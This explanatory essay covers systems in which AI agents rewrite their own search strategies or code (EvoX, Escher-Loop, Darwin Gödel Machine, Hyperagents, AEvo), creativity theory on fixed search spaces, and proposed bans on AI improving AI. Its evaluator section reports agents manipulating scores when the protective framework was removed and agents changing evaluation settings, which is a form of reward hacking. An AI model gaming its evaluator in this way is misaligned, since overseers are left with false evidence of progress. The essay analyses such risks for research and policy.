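In autoresearch, an agent may rewrite the whole training script, but it follows a search strategy chosen by a person: it always works from the current best version and keeps only edits that improve the score. Library learning gives a search new building blocks but usually leaves the strategy unchanged. Several systems from 2025 and 2026 let a language model rewrite the strategy as well, which changes which candidates the search is likely to reach.

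### Eurisko and its user

Douglas Lenat conceived Eurisko in 1976 as a program that would discover *heuristics*, or rules of thumb for finding useful ideas. According to Lenat's *EURISKO* (1983), the program stored heuristics in the same form as its other concepts, so a heuristic that modified mathematical concepts could also modify heuristics. His earlier program, AM, had made small changes to code, which worked well for mathematical concepts but nearly always produced useless heuristics. Lenat therefore designed a language in which a small change to a rule usually gave another meaningful rule. In about 500 hours on mathematics, Eurisko found 200 interesting concepts, of which 11 were valuable new heuristics. Lenat also let the program edit its own control code, but this "always resulted in bugs".

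Eurisko is best known for designing fleets that won a national tournament of the wargame Traveller in 1981 and 1982. Lenat reviewed its results after about every 12 hours of computing, removing heuristics he considered bad and rewarding those he liked. He gave himself 60% of the credit and Eurisko 40%, and wrote that neither could have won alone. The Alicia Patterson Foundation's *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of Its Own* mentions only "some help from its inventor". A commenter on *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, a LessWrong post, suspects that much of the success came from automating the game's tedious bookkeeping, which allowed many more fleets to be tested. We can't tell from the victories how much the self-modification mattered, because Lenat's choices and thousands of minutes of simulated battles also shaped the fleets.

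### How EvoX replaces its strategy

Newer systems allow cleaner tests because researchers can switch off the self-editing and rerun the search. *EvoX* (Liu, Agarwal and colleagues, February 2026) describes a search with two loops. The solution loop writes and scores programs, and the strategy loop rewrites the code that guides the solution loop.

For each new program, the strategy chooses an earlier program to modify, other programs to show the language model as inspiration, and the kind of change to request. This can be a small refinement, a structural redesign or any change at all. The search goes through these steps:

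1. Start with a strategy that picks earlier programs at random and allows any change.
2. Write and score a batch of W programs. In a run of 100 programs, W is 10.
3. Calculate the gain, Δ, by which the best score rose during the batch. If Δ reaches a set threshold, keep the strategy and return to step 2.
4. If it doesn't, have GPT-5 write a new strategy. The prompt includes earlier strategies, how well they worked, and statistics about the programs found so far.
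5. Check that the new strategy runs, and return to step 2 with all the earlier programs still available. If several attempts fail the check, keep the old strategy.

EvoX grades each strategy by the formula

J = Δ · log(1 + s) / √W

where s is the best score at the start of the batch. The logarithm gives more credit for gains from a high starting score, which are usually harder to achieve. A gain of 0.12 counts about 4.5 times as much from a starting score of 0.53 as from 0.10. As written, the formula gives no credit at all for a gain from zero.

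In one run, the task was to write a program that removes noise from a signal without delaying it or distorting it too much:

| Strategy's choice of programs to modify | Change requested | Gain in score |
|---|---|---|
| Random | Any | 0.03 |
| The best ones | Any | 0.01 |
| Ones that do well on different goals | Redesign | 0.12 |
| Ones the search has rarely used | Redesign | 0.06 |
| The best ones | Refinement | 0.03 |

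The largest gain came when the strategy began pairing programs with different strengths, such as one with smooth output and one with little delay. The language model then combined their methods.

### What the strategy loop contributed

Liu, Agarwal and colleagues tested EvoX on 196 tasks. On the 172 from Frontier-CS, a collection of open-ended programming problems, EvoX had a median score of 75.5 out of 100. The best of three other open systems (OpenEvolve, GEPA and ShinkaEvolve) reached 56.2 with the same number of iterations. On 14 other tasks in mathematics and computer systems, each tried with two language models, EvoX had or tied for the best average in 23 of 28 comparisons.

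These results don't isolate the effect of the strategy loop, because the other systems differ from EvoX in several ways. But the team also ran EvoX on the 14 tasks with its random starting strategy left unchanged. EvoX with rewriting had a better average than this version in 26 of 28 comparisons. On the signal task, Gemini 3.0 Pro averaged 0.735 with rewriting and 0.553 without it.

Many of the other differences were small. On two tasks, planning data transfers between cloud regions and a database task called LLM-SQL, the random strategy beat all three rival systems with both language models. Part of EvoX's lead over those systems therefore did not come from rewriting.

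The comparison also doesn't show whether a search needs to keep changing its strategy or only needs a better fixed one. The random strategy included no specific requests for refinements or redesigns, and a person could have written a fixed strategy that included them. On a geometry problem, the team started from four other established strategies, and EvoX improved on all four. This result makes it less likely that rewriting helps only when the initial strategy is poor, but it covers only one problem.

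### Optimizers that rewrite optimizers

EvoX's strategies change, but the procedure that writes them stays fixed. Liu, Guo and colleagues (2026) tried to remove this separate layer in *Escher-Loop*. Their system keeps one population of programs that solve a task and another of *optimizers*, programs that build the prompts for improving code. Optimizers are also code, so one can improve another.

In each round, several optimizers work from the same task programs, and the evaluator scores the new program each produces. The optimizers with better results gain Elo points from the others. One optimizer then rewrites a sample of the optimizers into a new optimizer. Rating the optimizers adds almost no work, because the system has to score the new task programs anyway.

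The researchers switched off different parts of the system on two problems. The kissing number problem asks how many equal balls can touch a central one, and circle packing asks how to fit circles tightly into a given shape. These are average best scores from repeated runs with equal token budgets:

| Version | Kissing number | Circle packing |
|---|---|---|
| One hand-written optimizer | 0.786 | 0.961 |
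| 50 hand-picked optimizers, never rewritten | 0.568 | 0.988 |
| Optimizers rewritten, but all ratings kept equal | 0.811 | 0.969 |
| Best evolved optimizer, then frozen | 0.925 | 0.973 |
| Full Escher-Loop | 0.963 | 0.987 |

The second row shows the direct test of self-editing. Without self-editing, the score fell sharply on the kissing number problem and stayed the same on circle packing. But the 50 fixed optimizers did much worse on the kissing number problem than a single hand-written one, so they were a weak comparison.

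The frozen optimizer, which an earlier run had found and which was then kept fixed, is a more informative comparison. On the kissing number problem, it closed nearly four fifths of the gap between the hand-written optimizer and the full system, so most of the benefit there apparently came from finding a good optimizer rather than from continuing to change it. On a third problem, the frozen optimizer did worse than the hand-written one.

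### A search policy for autoresearch

*GEAR* (Jeddi, Le and colleagues, 2026) returns to Karpathy's training script. An idea that fails at first may work after a later change, so GEAR keeps several versions of the script, including one that uses little memory and one that differs clearly from the rest. The agent, running Claude Opus 4.7, either edits one version or transfers an idea from one to another, a step called crossover. A *search policy* determines which versions to build on and which to keep.

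| Method | Where the search policy is | Best score after 100 experiments (lower is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Autoresearch | Keep only the best version | 0.98232 |
| GEAR-Prompt | In the agent's instructions | 0.98001 |
| GEAR-Fixed | In a program the agent can't edit | 0.97914 |
| GEAR-Evolve | In a program the agent may edit | 0.97658 |

The last two rows isolate the effect of self-editing, and they differ by 0.00256. Jeddi and colleagues compare one run of each method. Ferreira and colleagues found that repeated runs of a similar agent on this script varied by about ±0.0027, so the difference could be chance.

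The agent's six edits to the policy are sensible repairs. The original policy sometimes suggested crossover between a version and its own ancestor, which could add nothing new. The agent first blocked direct parents, then wrote a routine that traced the whole family tree. But the repairs didn't visibly make crossover more productive: it yielded a version worth keeping 72% of the time in GEAR-Evolve and 71% in GEAR-Fixed. Much of GEAR-Evolve's progress came from halving the batch size, which improved the score and freed memory for a deeper network. GEAR-Fixed could also have made this change, since it was an edit to the training script.

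### Agents that edit their own code

In 2003, Jürgen Schmidhuber proposed the *Gödel machine*, a program that rewrites itself once it has proved that the rewrite will help. According to *Hyper Algorithm Design Agent* (2026), nobody found a feasible way to build one before capable language-model agents arrived, and later systems replaced the proof with tests.

*Darwin Godel Machine* (2025) introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine (DGM), a system in which coding agents modify their own code. The DGM picks an agent from an archive, has it write a new version of itself, tests that version on programming tasks and adds it to the archive if it works. Earlier agents stay available, so the archive forms a growing tree of agents, as the survey *Self-Improvements in Modern Agentic Systems* (2026) describes it. The agents can't change how the system maintains the archive or picks agents from it.

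In *Hyperagents*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026) point out that the DGM has another fixed part, a hand-written procedure that examines each agent's failures and specifies what it should improve. This procedure was designed for coding. The DGM also relies on the overlap between coding and self-modification, since an agent that gets better at programming should get better at reprogramming itself. Getting better at writing poetry would not help an agent do that. Adding a higher-level agent to improve the improver doesn't solve the problem, because that agent would then be the fixed part.

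Their answer is the *hyperagent*, a single program that contains both the agent that does the task and the agent that makes improvements, which may edit any of this code, including its own. They ran each version five times on two tasks. One was to predict whether a conference accepted a paper. The other was to write reward functions, the scoring rules used to train a simulated robot. The table gives median test scores:

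| Version | Paper decisions | Robot rewards |
|---|---|---|
| Original DGM | 0.0 | 0.0 |
| Hyperagents with a frozen improver | 0.0 | 0.213 |
| Hyperagents without an archive | 0.0 | 0.116 |
| DGM, adapted to these tasks by hand | 0.590 | 0.348 |
| Full hyperagents | 0.710 | 0.372 |

The frozen improver did significantly worse than the full system on both tasks. The scores for paper decisions exaggerate the difference, because part of the improvement was learning to answer in the required format. The starting agent scored 0.0 only because it did not use that format. The full system's lead over the hand-adapted DGM was not statistically significant, so self-editing replaced some human work without clearly producing a better result.

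A separate experiment gives better evidence that the improver itself got better. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues froze improvers from these runs and had them work on a new task, grading solutions to difficult mathematics problems. In 50 rounds, the frozen improvers raised the median score by 0.620, while neither the original improver nor agents transferred from the hand-adapted DGM raised it at all. The evolved hyperagents had added a memory for earlier findings and a tool for tracking scores, which are useful on almost any task.

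This head start may mostly save time. After 200 rounds with self-editing on, hyperagents that started with the transferred code reached 0.640 and those that started from scratch reached 0.610, a difference that was again not significant. On coding, where the original DGM's fixed procedure fits the task, hyperagents reached 26.7% and the DGM reached 30.7%.

### A supervisor that may not submit candidates

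*Harnessing Agentic Evolution* (Zhang, Gu and colleagues, 2026) presents AEvo, a system in which a *meta-agent* reads the record of a search, changes how the search works and decides how long to run it before the next review. The meta-agent can rewrite a conventional search procedure or change the goals, notes and tools of another agent that does the searching, but it may not write candidates itself.

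On a task to speed up a program for a simulated processor, GPT-5.4 working through the coding agent Codex got the program down to 1,667 clock cycles. With AEvo, the same model reached 1,138. Codex on its own tended to stop early, while AEvo kept the search going, so the gain may come partly from searching longer. No experiment switched off only the meta-agent's edits. The closest one removed the meta-agent's detailed working instructions, and the best of its three runs reached 1,407 cycles.

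### What the systems may not change

| System | What it may edit | What it may not edit |
|---|---|---|
| EvoX | Solutions and the strategy | Scores, batch length and the strategy-writing procedure |
| Escher-Loop | Task programs and optimizers | Task evaluator and rules for rating and sampling |
| GEAR-Evolve | Training script and search policy | Data pipeline, evaluator and five-minute limit |
| DGM | The agent's code | Archive rules, parent selection and the procedure that suggests improvements |
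| Hyperagents | The task agent and the improver | Tasks, evaluation and parent selection |
| AEvo | The search procedure, or the searching agent's goals, notes and tools | Evaluator and candidate records |

Some of these limits were chosen for convenience. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues kept parent selection fixed in their main experiments to isolate the effect of self-editing, and they have begun to test versions that can change how parents are selected.

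The weights of the underlying language models also stay the same in all six systems. When a hyperagent rewrites itself, it changes the prompts, tools and other code around the model but doesn't retrain the model that writes the edits. Liu, Agarwal and colleagues mention that ThetaEvolve and TTT-Discover do the reverse, training the language model during the search without adapting the search strategy.

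A fixed budget matters because almost any search does better with more trials. If a system could extend its own run, a higher score might only reflect the longer run. Giving each system the same number of rounds doesn't fully solve the problem, because some systems' rounds cost more. On two standard benchmarks, AEvo beat the strongest conventional method by about ten percentage points, but each of its rounds cost about three times as much.

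Limits on file and network access keep the edits inside the experiment. Hyperagents run in isolated containers without general internet access. These limits vary in strength. EvoX's prompt includes an instruction that scores are read-only, while AEvo's design puts the evaluator out of reach of both agents.

Even AEvo's separation was incomplete in practice. In the processor task, technical restrictions prevented the searching agent from saving results to the main record, so it saved them in its own workspace. The meta-agent later copied the results, including the scores, into the main record.

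### Why the evaluator has to stay fixed

A system can safely experiment with its search strategy because the evaluator's scores stop rising when the strategy is bad. It has no similar way to detect a bad evaluator.

Let E(x) be the score that evaluator E gives candidate x. B is an improvement on A if E(B) > E(A). If the search can replace E with a more generous evaluator, E′, it can obtain

E′(A) > E(A)

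without changing A at all. In autoresearch, for example, an agent that replaced the held-out text with endless copies of one sentence could bring the score close to zero, which would look like a near-perfect result, with a model that had learned almost nothing about language.

Scoring the old candidate again doesn't fully solve the problem. Suppose the old evaluator gives A 70 points and B 60, while the new one gives A 75 and B 80. Whether the search has made progress depends on which evaluator is right, and the scores alone don't show which one is. Choosing between them requires a further standard, and if the search can change that standard too, judging the change requires another. "Improvement" therefore has a definite meaning only if at least one standard is outside the search's control.

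An optimizer's rating in Escher-Loop depends on which other optimizers it competes with and which task programs they receive, and both change constantly. But the same task evaluator decides every contest, so optimizers can't raise their ratings by switching to an easier test.

Agents exploit evaluators they can reach. When Zhang, Gu and colleagues removed AEvo's protective framework, one of three runs found a fast, valid program (1,167 cycles). The other two manipulated the score and produced no valid result. According to an OpenAI account quoted in Zvi Mowshowitz's *AI #195* (November 2026), agents at the company changed evaluation settings in July 2026.

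Even an evaluator that nobody can alter may reward the wrong thing. Under Traveller's rules, a hit on a ship's crew reduced the crew to the next lower power of ten, so a crew of 370 fell to 100. Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and gave them 101, so the first hit removed one person and had no effect on the ship. Lenat acknowledged that the program had found loopholes in the game, not principles of naval design. The organizers changed the rules for 1982, making many of Eurisko's best designs illegal or useless, but Eurisko found new loopholes and won again.

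## When is a search space still fixed by people?

In the systems that rewrite their own search procedures, people still fix the goal, because the search cannot change the evaluator. It is harder to say whether people also fix the candidates. In one sense they always do, since the system can only produce candidates that its rules allow. But people can set those rules without knowing which candidates they will produce.

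### Why no search ever leaves its space

Suppose a search has the working space W_t at step t, and a rule produces the next one from W_t and the scores so far. Different scores lead to different expansions, so collect all of them in one set:

S = every candidate that belongs to W_t at some step t, for some possible scores

S depends only on the starting space and the rule, which both exist before the run begins. The expanding search is therefore also an ordinary search of the fixed set S, with a strategy that picks only from W_t at step t.

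In Tran-The and colleagues' method for unbounded Bayesian optimization, for example, the search box grows and eventually contains any finite setting, so S is the set of all combinations of real numbers. The program runs the same trials whether we describe it as enlarging a box or as searching all of S, starting with nearby settings. Naming a useful program fragment also usually leaves S unchanged and affects only what is easy to find.

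A reader called Mark applied this reasoning to self-modifying programs in a comment on cognitive scientist Margaret Boden's essay *Can computer models help us to understand human creativity?* (National Humanities Center, 2010). He argued that if a program can rewrite itself, its rules must have allowed this from the start, so it hasn't really broken out of them.

The argument is valid, but it applies to people as well as software. If someone stops a run and types in a new optimizer, one can count that person as part of the system, and S then includes everything they might type. Similarly, every scientific paper belongs to the set of texts that fit on its pages. If staying inside such a set makes a search space fixed, human researchers have a fixed search space too.

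### Exploring a space and transforming it

People do distinguish between finding something new under existing rules and changing the rules. Boden (2009), in *Computer Models of Creativity*, calls a style of thinking a *conceptual space*. Its rules determine what belongs to it, as grammar determines which sentences are English. *Exploratory creativity* finds new things within the space. *Transformational creativity* alters or drops one of the rules, so that people can have ideas they could not have had before. (A third kind, combinational creativity, joins familiar ideas in unfamiliar ways.)

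Boden's standard example is the structure of benzene. Chemists had assumed that organic molecules were strings of carbon atoms, and no search under that rule could produce a ring. August Kekulé changed the rule, which opened up a branch of chemistry. *Transformational Creativity in Science* (2025) uses Boden's term "enabling constraints" for rules like this, which determine what makes sense within a field.

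In another comment on the National Humanities Center essay, the computer scientist Alan Bundy questioned how deep the distinction between exploring and transforming a space goes. A rugby team explores when it finds a new tactic within the rules, and the sport's governing board transforms the game when it changes them. But the board is also exploring, because it searches a higher space of possible rule changes for ones that make the game safe and attractive. Bundy thought this explained why people hesitate to call computers creative. When a program changes its rules, a programmer has usually already done the difficult part by building the higher space.

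Boden agreed that the line isn't sharp, since even a trivial rule change allows something that was impossible before. She compared two evolutionary art programs. William Latham's could make only small changes, such as altering a number, and its images kept his style. Karl Sims's could put one image-making program inside another, and its images often looked nothing like their ancestors. Latham's method is close to ordinary hyperparameter tuning, while Sims's is close to a search over program structure. Both programs still follow rules that a person wrote.

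### Wiggins's account

Wiggins (2006), in *A preliminary framework for description, analysis and comparison of creative systems*, made these ideas precise. The account has four main parts:

- **U**, the universe, contains every possible candidate, including those the current rules exclude.
- **R** is the set of rules that decide which members of U belong to the conceptual space, C.
- **T** is the set of rules for getting from one candidate to the next.
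- **E** is the set of rules for judging a candidate's value.

In an automated search, C is the search space, T the search strategy and E the evaluator. Suppose R allows four learning rates and three depths, and the networks would reach these accuracies:

| Learning rate | 2 layers | 4 layers | 8 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 80% | 78% | 70% |
| 0.01 | 86% | 84% | 75% |
| 0.001 | 83% | 88% | 92% |
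| 0.0001 | 75% | 80% | 85% |

T starts in the top left corner. It tries every one-step change to a single setting, takes the best one if it improves accuracy, and otherwise stops. T moves down to a network with 86% accuracy and stops there, because the neighbouring networks have only 80%, 83% and 84%. C also contains a network with 92% accuracy, but this T can't reach it.

One remedy is to change T so that the search can alter both settings at once. The search then goes from 86% to 88% to 92%. Wiggins calls this a *T-transformation*. Adding a column for 16 layers would be an *R-transformation*, because it changes which networks belong to the space. Even if one of the new networks reached 94%, the search would still stop at 86% under the original T, because a larger space doesn't help a search that can't reach the new part.

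Wiggins points out that an outside observer often can't tell these changes apart, and that changing R isn't necessarily the greater achievement. A new rule may admit only a single mediocre candidate. A search may also find something remarkable under unchanged rules, as AutoML-Zero did when it rediscovered backpropagation without any change to its list of operations.

A program can also search for rules. Suppose it adds a deeper network to the table whenever its search gets stuck. At a higher level, its candidates are versions of R, and it needs rules for moving between them and judging them. Wiggins therefore describes transformation as exploration one level up. At that level, a change of rules counts as valuable if it leads to a new candidate that is valuable under the original E.

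EvoX closely fits this description. A language model rewrites T, and the system grades each new strategy by how much it raises the score under an unchanged E. The rules for valid solutions, R, also stay the same, so EvoX transforms its strategy but not its space. *Creativity and Markov Decision Processes* (2024) summarizes Ritchie's later version of the framework, in which the higher level may also change the evaluation rules, though EvoX doesn't allow this.

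Boden replied that exploration and transformation are still distinct, because exploration leaves all the initial rules of the space alone and transformation changes some of them, even if the higher rules used to change them stay the same. Both accounts can be right, since Wiggins shows that one formal scheme can describe both processes, while Boden is concerned with whether the rules people began with still hold. *Universe of Thoughts* (2025) applies her idea to language models by letting a model change some of a problem's rules while the requirements of the task stay fixed, but someone still has to decide which rules the model may change.

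Bundy hoped for a search space that is its own higher space, so that exploring it could also transform it. Hyperagents come close because the program that makes improvements can also edit itself.

### What an overseer learns from the boundary

An *overseer*, someone who needs to know in advance what a search will try, learns little from knowing that the search space is "all programs that fit in this file." That set is fixed, but if the file holds 30,000 characters and each can take 96 values, it contains about 10^59,468 texts. They include the original training script, every improvement an agent might make to it, and an enormous amount of gibberish.

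The main difficulty for an overseer is how much the candidates can differ in kind, rather than how many there are. Unbounded Bayesian optimization has infinitely many candidates, but each assigns values to the same few settings, so an overseer who has read the list of settings knows what kind of thing to expect. When an agent searches over programs, two candidates that fit in the same file may have nothing else in common. An overseer can run a program to see what it does, but only after the agent has written it.

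The search space also stays the same when people replace the searcher, although the results can change a great deal, as they did when Ferreira and colleagues switched language models. Knowing only the limits of the space would not have been enough to predict this change.

Luke and Cronin, in *Transformation Is All You Need*, offer a way to describe what the boundary leaves out. They drop the rules about which ideas are valid and ask instead how likely each idea is:

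P(r | L)

This is the probability that a thinker arrives at idea r, given L, the ideas they already know. On this view, Kekulé's rules always allowed a benzene ring, but it was so unusual that he was unlikely to think of it. Transformation changes the probabilities while the set of possible ideas stays the same.

A language model usually writes by drawing each piece of text at random, and almost no text has a probability of exactly zero unless the software cuts off unlikely options. The reachable space is therefore nearly everything the file can hold, whichever model does the writing. The probabilities determine what the search will actually try. A program with a one-in-a-billion chance of appearing in each trial has about a one-in-10-million chance of appearing in 100 trials. If a new search strategy raises the chance per trial to 1%, the chance over 100 trials rises to about 63%, but the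 reachable space stays the same.

Boden made a similar point in reply to a reader who said that people are behind everything a computer does. She accepted that the programmer is ultimately responsible, but argued that programmers often can't predict what their program will do, especially if it can change itself.

### Four tests

"Fixed by people" can mean several things, and each suggests a different test:

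- **Listing:** Could people have listed the candidates in advance?
- **Primitives:** Who supplied the building blocks?
- **Stopping:** What ends the expansion?
- **Budget:** What can the search find with the trials it has?

Seven of the systems give these answers:

| System | Listing | Primitives | Stopping | Budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Progressive NAS | Yes, by computer: about 10^12 distinct cells | People: eight operations | A preset limit of five blocks | 1,160 trained networks |
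| Neural Search-space Evolution | In principle: about 10^110 architectures | People: 27 operations | Too few untried operations remain | About 2,000 scored architectures per round |
| Unbounded Bayesian optimization | No, but one formula covers them all | People: the list of settings | Nothing; the box grows with every trial | One combination of values per trial |
| AutoML-Zero | Only as "all programs up to this length" | People: 65 basic operations | A limit on program length | Roughly 10^13 programs in five days |
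| AgentNAS | Not beforehand; yes, once the model has written the slots | The language model, using an existing code library | At most 20 slots with eight alternatives each | Up to 160 networks while designing the seed and 160 in the slots |
| Autoresearch | Only as "all programs that fit in the file" | The language model, using existing programming tools | No preset limit on what it adds; a person stops the run | About 100 programs a night |
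| EvoX | Only as "all valid solutions and strategies" | The language model, with three kinds of change that people defined | A fixed number of rounds | 100 programs and at most nine useful changes of strategy |

The figure for AutoML-Zero is the search speed that Real and colleagues report, multiplied by the number of processor cores and the length of a run. EvoX reviews its strategy after every ten programs, so in a run of 100 programs, nine reviews come early enough for a new strategy to affect the search.

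The listing test is more useful if passing it means that people can tell from the written rules what every candidate is made of, and can name things that no candidate can contain. Progressive NAS passes easily, since no cell built from the eight operations that Liu, Zoph and colleagues supplied can contain an attention layer. The file that an autoresearch agent edits has no comparable exclusions, apart from what the hardware and the time limit rule out. Requiring only that a computer can eventually print every candidate would let "all programs that fit in the file" pass. Even Progressive NAS would fail if a person had to be able to read every candidate, since reading 10^12 cells at one per second would take over 30,000 years.

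### Where the tests disagree

People supplied every operation in AutoML-Zero. They couldn't foresee the programs the search would build, but they could rule some out. Real and colleagues note that their language can't express convolution or batch normalization, partly because a program processes one example at a time. Batch normalization adjusts a network's internal values using several examples at once.

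AgentNAS gives nearly the opposite result. People wrote none of its modules, but the language model finishes the list before the conventional search begins, so a reviewer would have no more than 160 modules to read. People supplied more of the parts in AutoML-Zero, but AgentNAS is easier to oversee if people want to check the options before the search begins.

That answer depends on when the search begins. *Towards a Formal Creativity Theory* (2024) argues that one can tell transformation from well-prepared exploration only by choosing a starting point, because anything learned before that point counts as preparation. With the same AgentNAS software, the space is fixed if the search is counted from the start of evolution, but the system writes its own space halfway through if the search is counted from the language model's first proposed network.

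In Neural Search-space Evolution, the program also searches only options that people gave it. This remains true if people add new operations to the pool partway through, as Ci and colleagues suggest, even though the space then grows during the project.

An expansion that never stops can also be harmless. The boxes that Ha and colleagues and Tran-The and colleagues search can keep growing without ever adding a new kind of candidate. An autoresearch agent tries only about 100 programs overnight, but any of them might contain something its overseer has never seen. A rule for when growth ends is therefore a poor guide to how predictable the search is.

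A larger budget can make a search likely to find programs that were previously only a theoretical possibility. Real and colleagues write that good programs can be as rare as one in 10^12, even for a trivial task. With AgentNAS's 160 trials, a random search would have a chance of about one in 6 billion of finding a program that rare. A smaller budget makes the results easier to check after the run, since someone could read 100 programs the next morning but not 10^13. It doesn't help anyone know beforehand what the agent will write.

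Even a complete list of parts doesn't determine what a candidate can do. Boden describes an experiment at the University of Sussex in which researchers used an evolutionary program to design an oscillator, a circuit that produces a regular signal. The program instead produced a primitive radio receiver that picked up signals from a nearby computer monitor. Its behaviour depended on accidents such as a soldering iron left plugged in. People had supplied the components, the rules for changing the circuit and the goal, but nobody had considered that the circuit boards could act as aerials.

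The revised listing test is the most informative of the four for an overseer, because it concerns what people can know before the run. By that standard, people fix the search spaces of Progressive NAS, Neural Search-space Evolution and unbounded Bayesian optimization. They fix AutoML-Zero's space more loosely, since they know the ingredients but not the algorithms that may result. In AgentNAS, they fix the space only after the language model has written it and someone has had a chance to read it. In autoresearch and EvoX, people fix the evaluator and the budget but have only a vague idea of the candidates.

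### A human space that nobody chose

One could object that language models still search a space set by people, because they learned from papers and code that people wrote. Jeong and colleagues themselves attribute the models' ability to design networks to the research literature the models have absorbed. On this view, training on that literature defines the search space much as a handwritten list of options would, but on a far larger scale.

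There is good evidence for part of this, since agents have mostly reused known techniques, and separate models have sometimes settled on the same type of network. An overseer who knows the literature can therefore guess better than the file's size would suggest.

But people can write every part of a space without anyone deciding what it should contain. The scientists who wrote the papers weren't proposing options for a particular training run. Developers select training data and people write prompts, but they don't normally approve every optimizer or layer type the model might use. Jeong and colleagues call the space of networks that a language model can write "essentially unbounded", even though they trace the model's knowledge to human work.

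LLMasTool uses a human-defined search space that people can review. Its modules come from existing code libraries, and anyone can print the list of modules and remove an entry. A language model has no such list, so its users must think of a technique before they can forbid it by name, and the model may still write something equivalent under another name.

People can therefore have more control over a search space that contains fewer human ideas. AutoML-Zero has few human ideas about machine learning built in, but people chose every operation. An agent that edits training code can draw on decades of human ideas about the field, even though nobody has decided which ones it may try.

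## Should a fixed search space exempt automated search from a ban on AI improving AI?

Several groups want governments to prohibit or restrict autoresearch, in which an AI system helps to improve other AI systems. According to *Bare Minimum Mitigations for Autonomous AI Development* (2025), scientists from several countries proposed a red line in 2024 that would forbid AI systems from improving themselves or each other unless people explicitly approve and help. If "AI system" is read broadly, this red line could cover the kind of software that people have used for decades to tune learning rates.

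A ban could exempt any search whose candidates people fixed in advance. No published proposal seems to include this exemption explicitly, but any workable ban has to allow ordinary tuning somehow.

### The case for an exemption

Grid search tries every combination of settings on a list that a person wrote, so that person has accepted every possible result before the program starts, and the program only ranks them. A ban that covered grid search would apply to a hospital using it to train a scan classifier and to students using it for homework. Inspectors would either ignore the rule or spend their time on cases that nobody is worried about.

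A fixed space also limits what a search can achieve, because no number of trials can find anything better than the best candidate in it. Grid search doesn't improve with use either, so a program that has tuned a thousand models is no better at tuning the next one. The runaway feedback that these bans are meant to prevent requires improvements that make further improvements easier.

This is a good argument for exempting grid search, but a much weaker one for exempting fixed spaces in general. Suppose a language model writes a list of modules, as in AgentNAS, and a conventional algorithm then finds the best combination. If the result is a better language model, it can write the next list. Each round would be exempt because it searches a fixed list, even though the list changes between rounds and the model writing it keeps improving. Grid search is harmless here mainly because its results don't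 feed back into the searcher, and a fixed space doesn't guarantee that.

The exemption would also need a strict definition of "fixed", because the set of all programs that fit in a given file is fixed, and accepting that set would exempt autoresearch.

### Rules about what does the searching

*A Narrow Path*, a plan that the non-profit ControlAI published in 2024, sets four safety conditions, one of which is "No AIs improving AIs". *Note 1* (2024), a critique of the plan, explains that ControlAI wanted to keep feedback between AI systems slow enough for people to supervise. The plan rules out AIs with "a major role in the research or development of improving AIs". An AI may still write "trivial functions" or correct typos, but a language model may not train itself by optimizing its parameters.

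The critique calls this boundary "extremely fuzzy" and gives hyperparameter search as an example. Its author would consider a function that runs such a search trivial. Many programmers now let an AI assistant draft a function and then edit it, and it's unclear how much time the assistant must save before its role becomes major. The author expected AI companies to push hard against any such limit, and thought it would end up either too strict to implement or too weak to be useful. The example also shows a gap in the fixed-space exemption, which covers the search but doesn't settle whether an AI may write the code that runs it.

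ControlAI replied that the policy enforcing this condition applies only to "found systems", meaning AI systems found by mathematical optimization rather than code that people wrote. In its view, this leaves most harmless software alone and makes the policy much less burdensome. The restriction does exempt grid search. But a critic responded that the policy would still be fairly onerous, because training uses mathematical optimization to find the weights of ChatGPT and nearly every other useful AI system. The reply also leaves open when a found system's role becomes major.

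"Found" and "fixed" divide the search methods quite differently:

| Search | Is the searcher a found system? | Did people fix the options? |
|---|---|---|
| TPE on the 14 settings of the autoresearch script | No, people wrote its rules | Yes |
| AutoML-Zero | No, people wrote the evolutionary algorithm | Only the 65 basic operations |
| Reinforcement-learning architecture search | Yes, a trained network proposes the cells | Yes, including all eight operations |
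| Qwen3.5-27B choosing values for the 14 settings | Yes | Yes |
| Autoresearch | Yes | No |

TPE passes both tests and autoresearch fails both. The other three are harder to classify. ControlAI's rule covers a trained controller that can only arrange eight familiar operations, even though its search space is fixed. AutoML-Zero can assemble whole learning algorithms that nobody has listed, but the rule doesn't cover it because people wrote its search strategy.

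Some systems are partly written by people and partly found by optimization. Progressive architecture search follows hand-written rules but ranks cells with a predictor fitted to earlier results. The optimizer Lion came out of an evolutionary search, and people then simplified it. If "found system" covers any program discovered by optimization, training a model with Lion might be illegal while training it with AdamW is allowed, even though anyone can read both update rules. If the simplification made Lion count as human-written, a developer could avoid the ban by having someone tidy up whatever the search produced.

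ControlAI's later brief, *A New Regulator for Advanced AI Systems*, would stop AI systems from building or improving others, "particularly those not directly written by humans". "Those" could refer to the systems that make the improvements or to the systems they improve. If it means the systems being improved, hand-written TPE is a particular concern whenever it tunes a neural network, because nobody writes a network's weights directly. The prohibition also applies to models below the brief's computing thresholds, so being small would not exempt an experiment.

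The essay *Dangers of Closed-Loop AI* instead suggests restricting "closed-loop" AI, which can use information about its own results to get better. Its author thinks open-loop AI is safer because a person has to make the improvements and can apply human judgement. By this test, TPE would be closed-loop because it learns from earlier scores, but grid search and random search, which ignore those scores, would be open-loop, even when all three use the same list. Reynolds replied that most advanced process-manufacturing systems already use some form of closed-loop AI control, often with neural networks. Like the objection about grid search, this reply suggests that a simple technical category includes too much ordinary engineering.

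### A rule about the effect of research

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025) at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) drafted *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* for a coalition led by the United States and China. The agreement would restrict research based on what it would achieve. It covers work on training general-purpose AI that would significantly raise capabilities towards superintelligence or "dramatically reduce the computational resources required". Research on specific applications, such as medical diagnosis, would remain permitted as long as it doesn't advance general abilities towards that level. An international office would sort restricted research into work that governments monitor and work that they ban.

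This test does not depend on the search space. An agent could freely rewrite code for recognizing collisions in dashcam videos, but a TPE search over a short list of options would be restricted if it made general-purpose models much cheaper to train.

Ordinary tuning can greatly reduce the computation needed to train a model. In the experiment by Mlodozeniec and colleagues, tuning each type of component separately reduced the training needed by a factor of 2.3. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a 2.3-fold reduction equals about nine months of average progress (log 2.3 / log 3 ≈ 0.76 years). The reduction might be smaller for larger models. It came from tuning known kinds of hyperparameter, so an exemption for fixed search spaces would have covered it.

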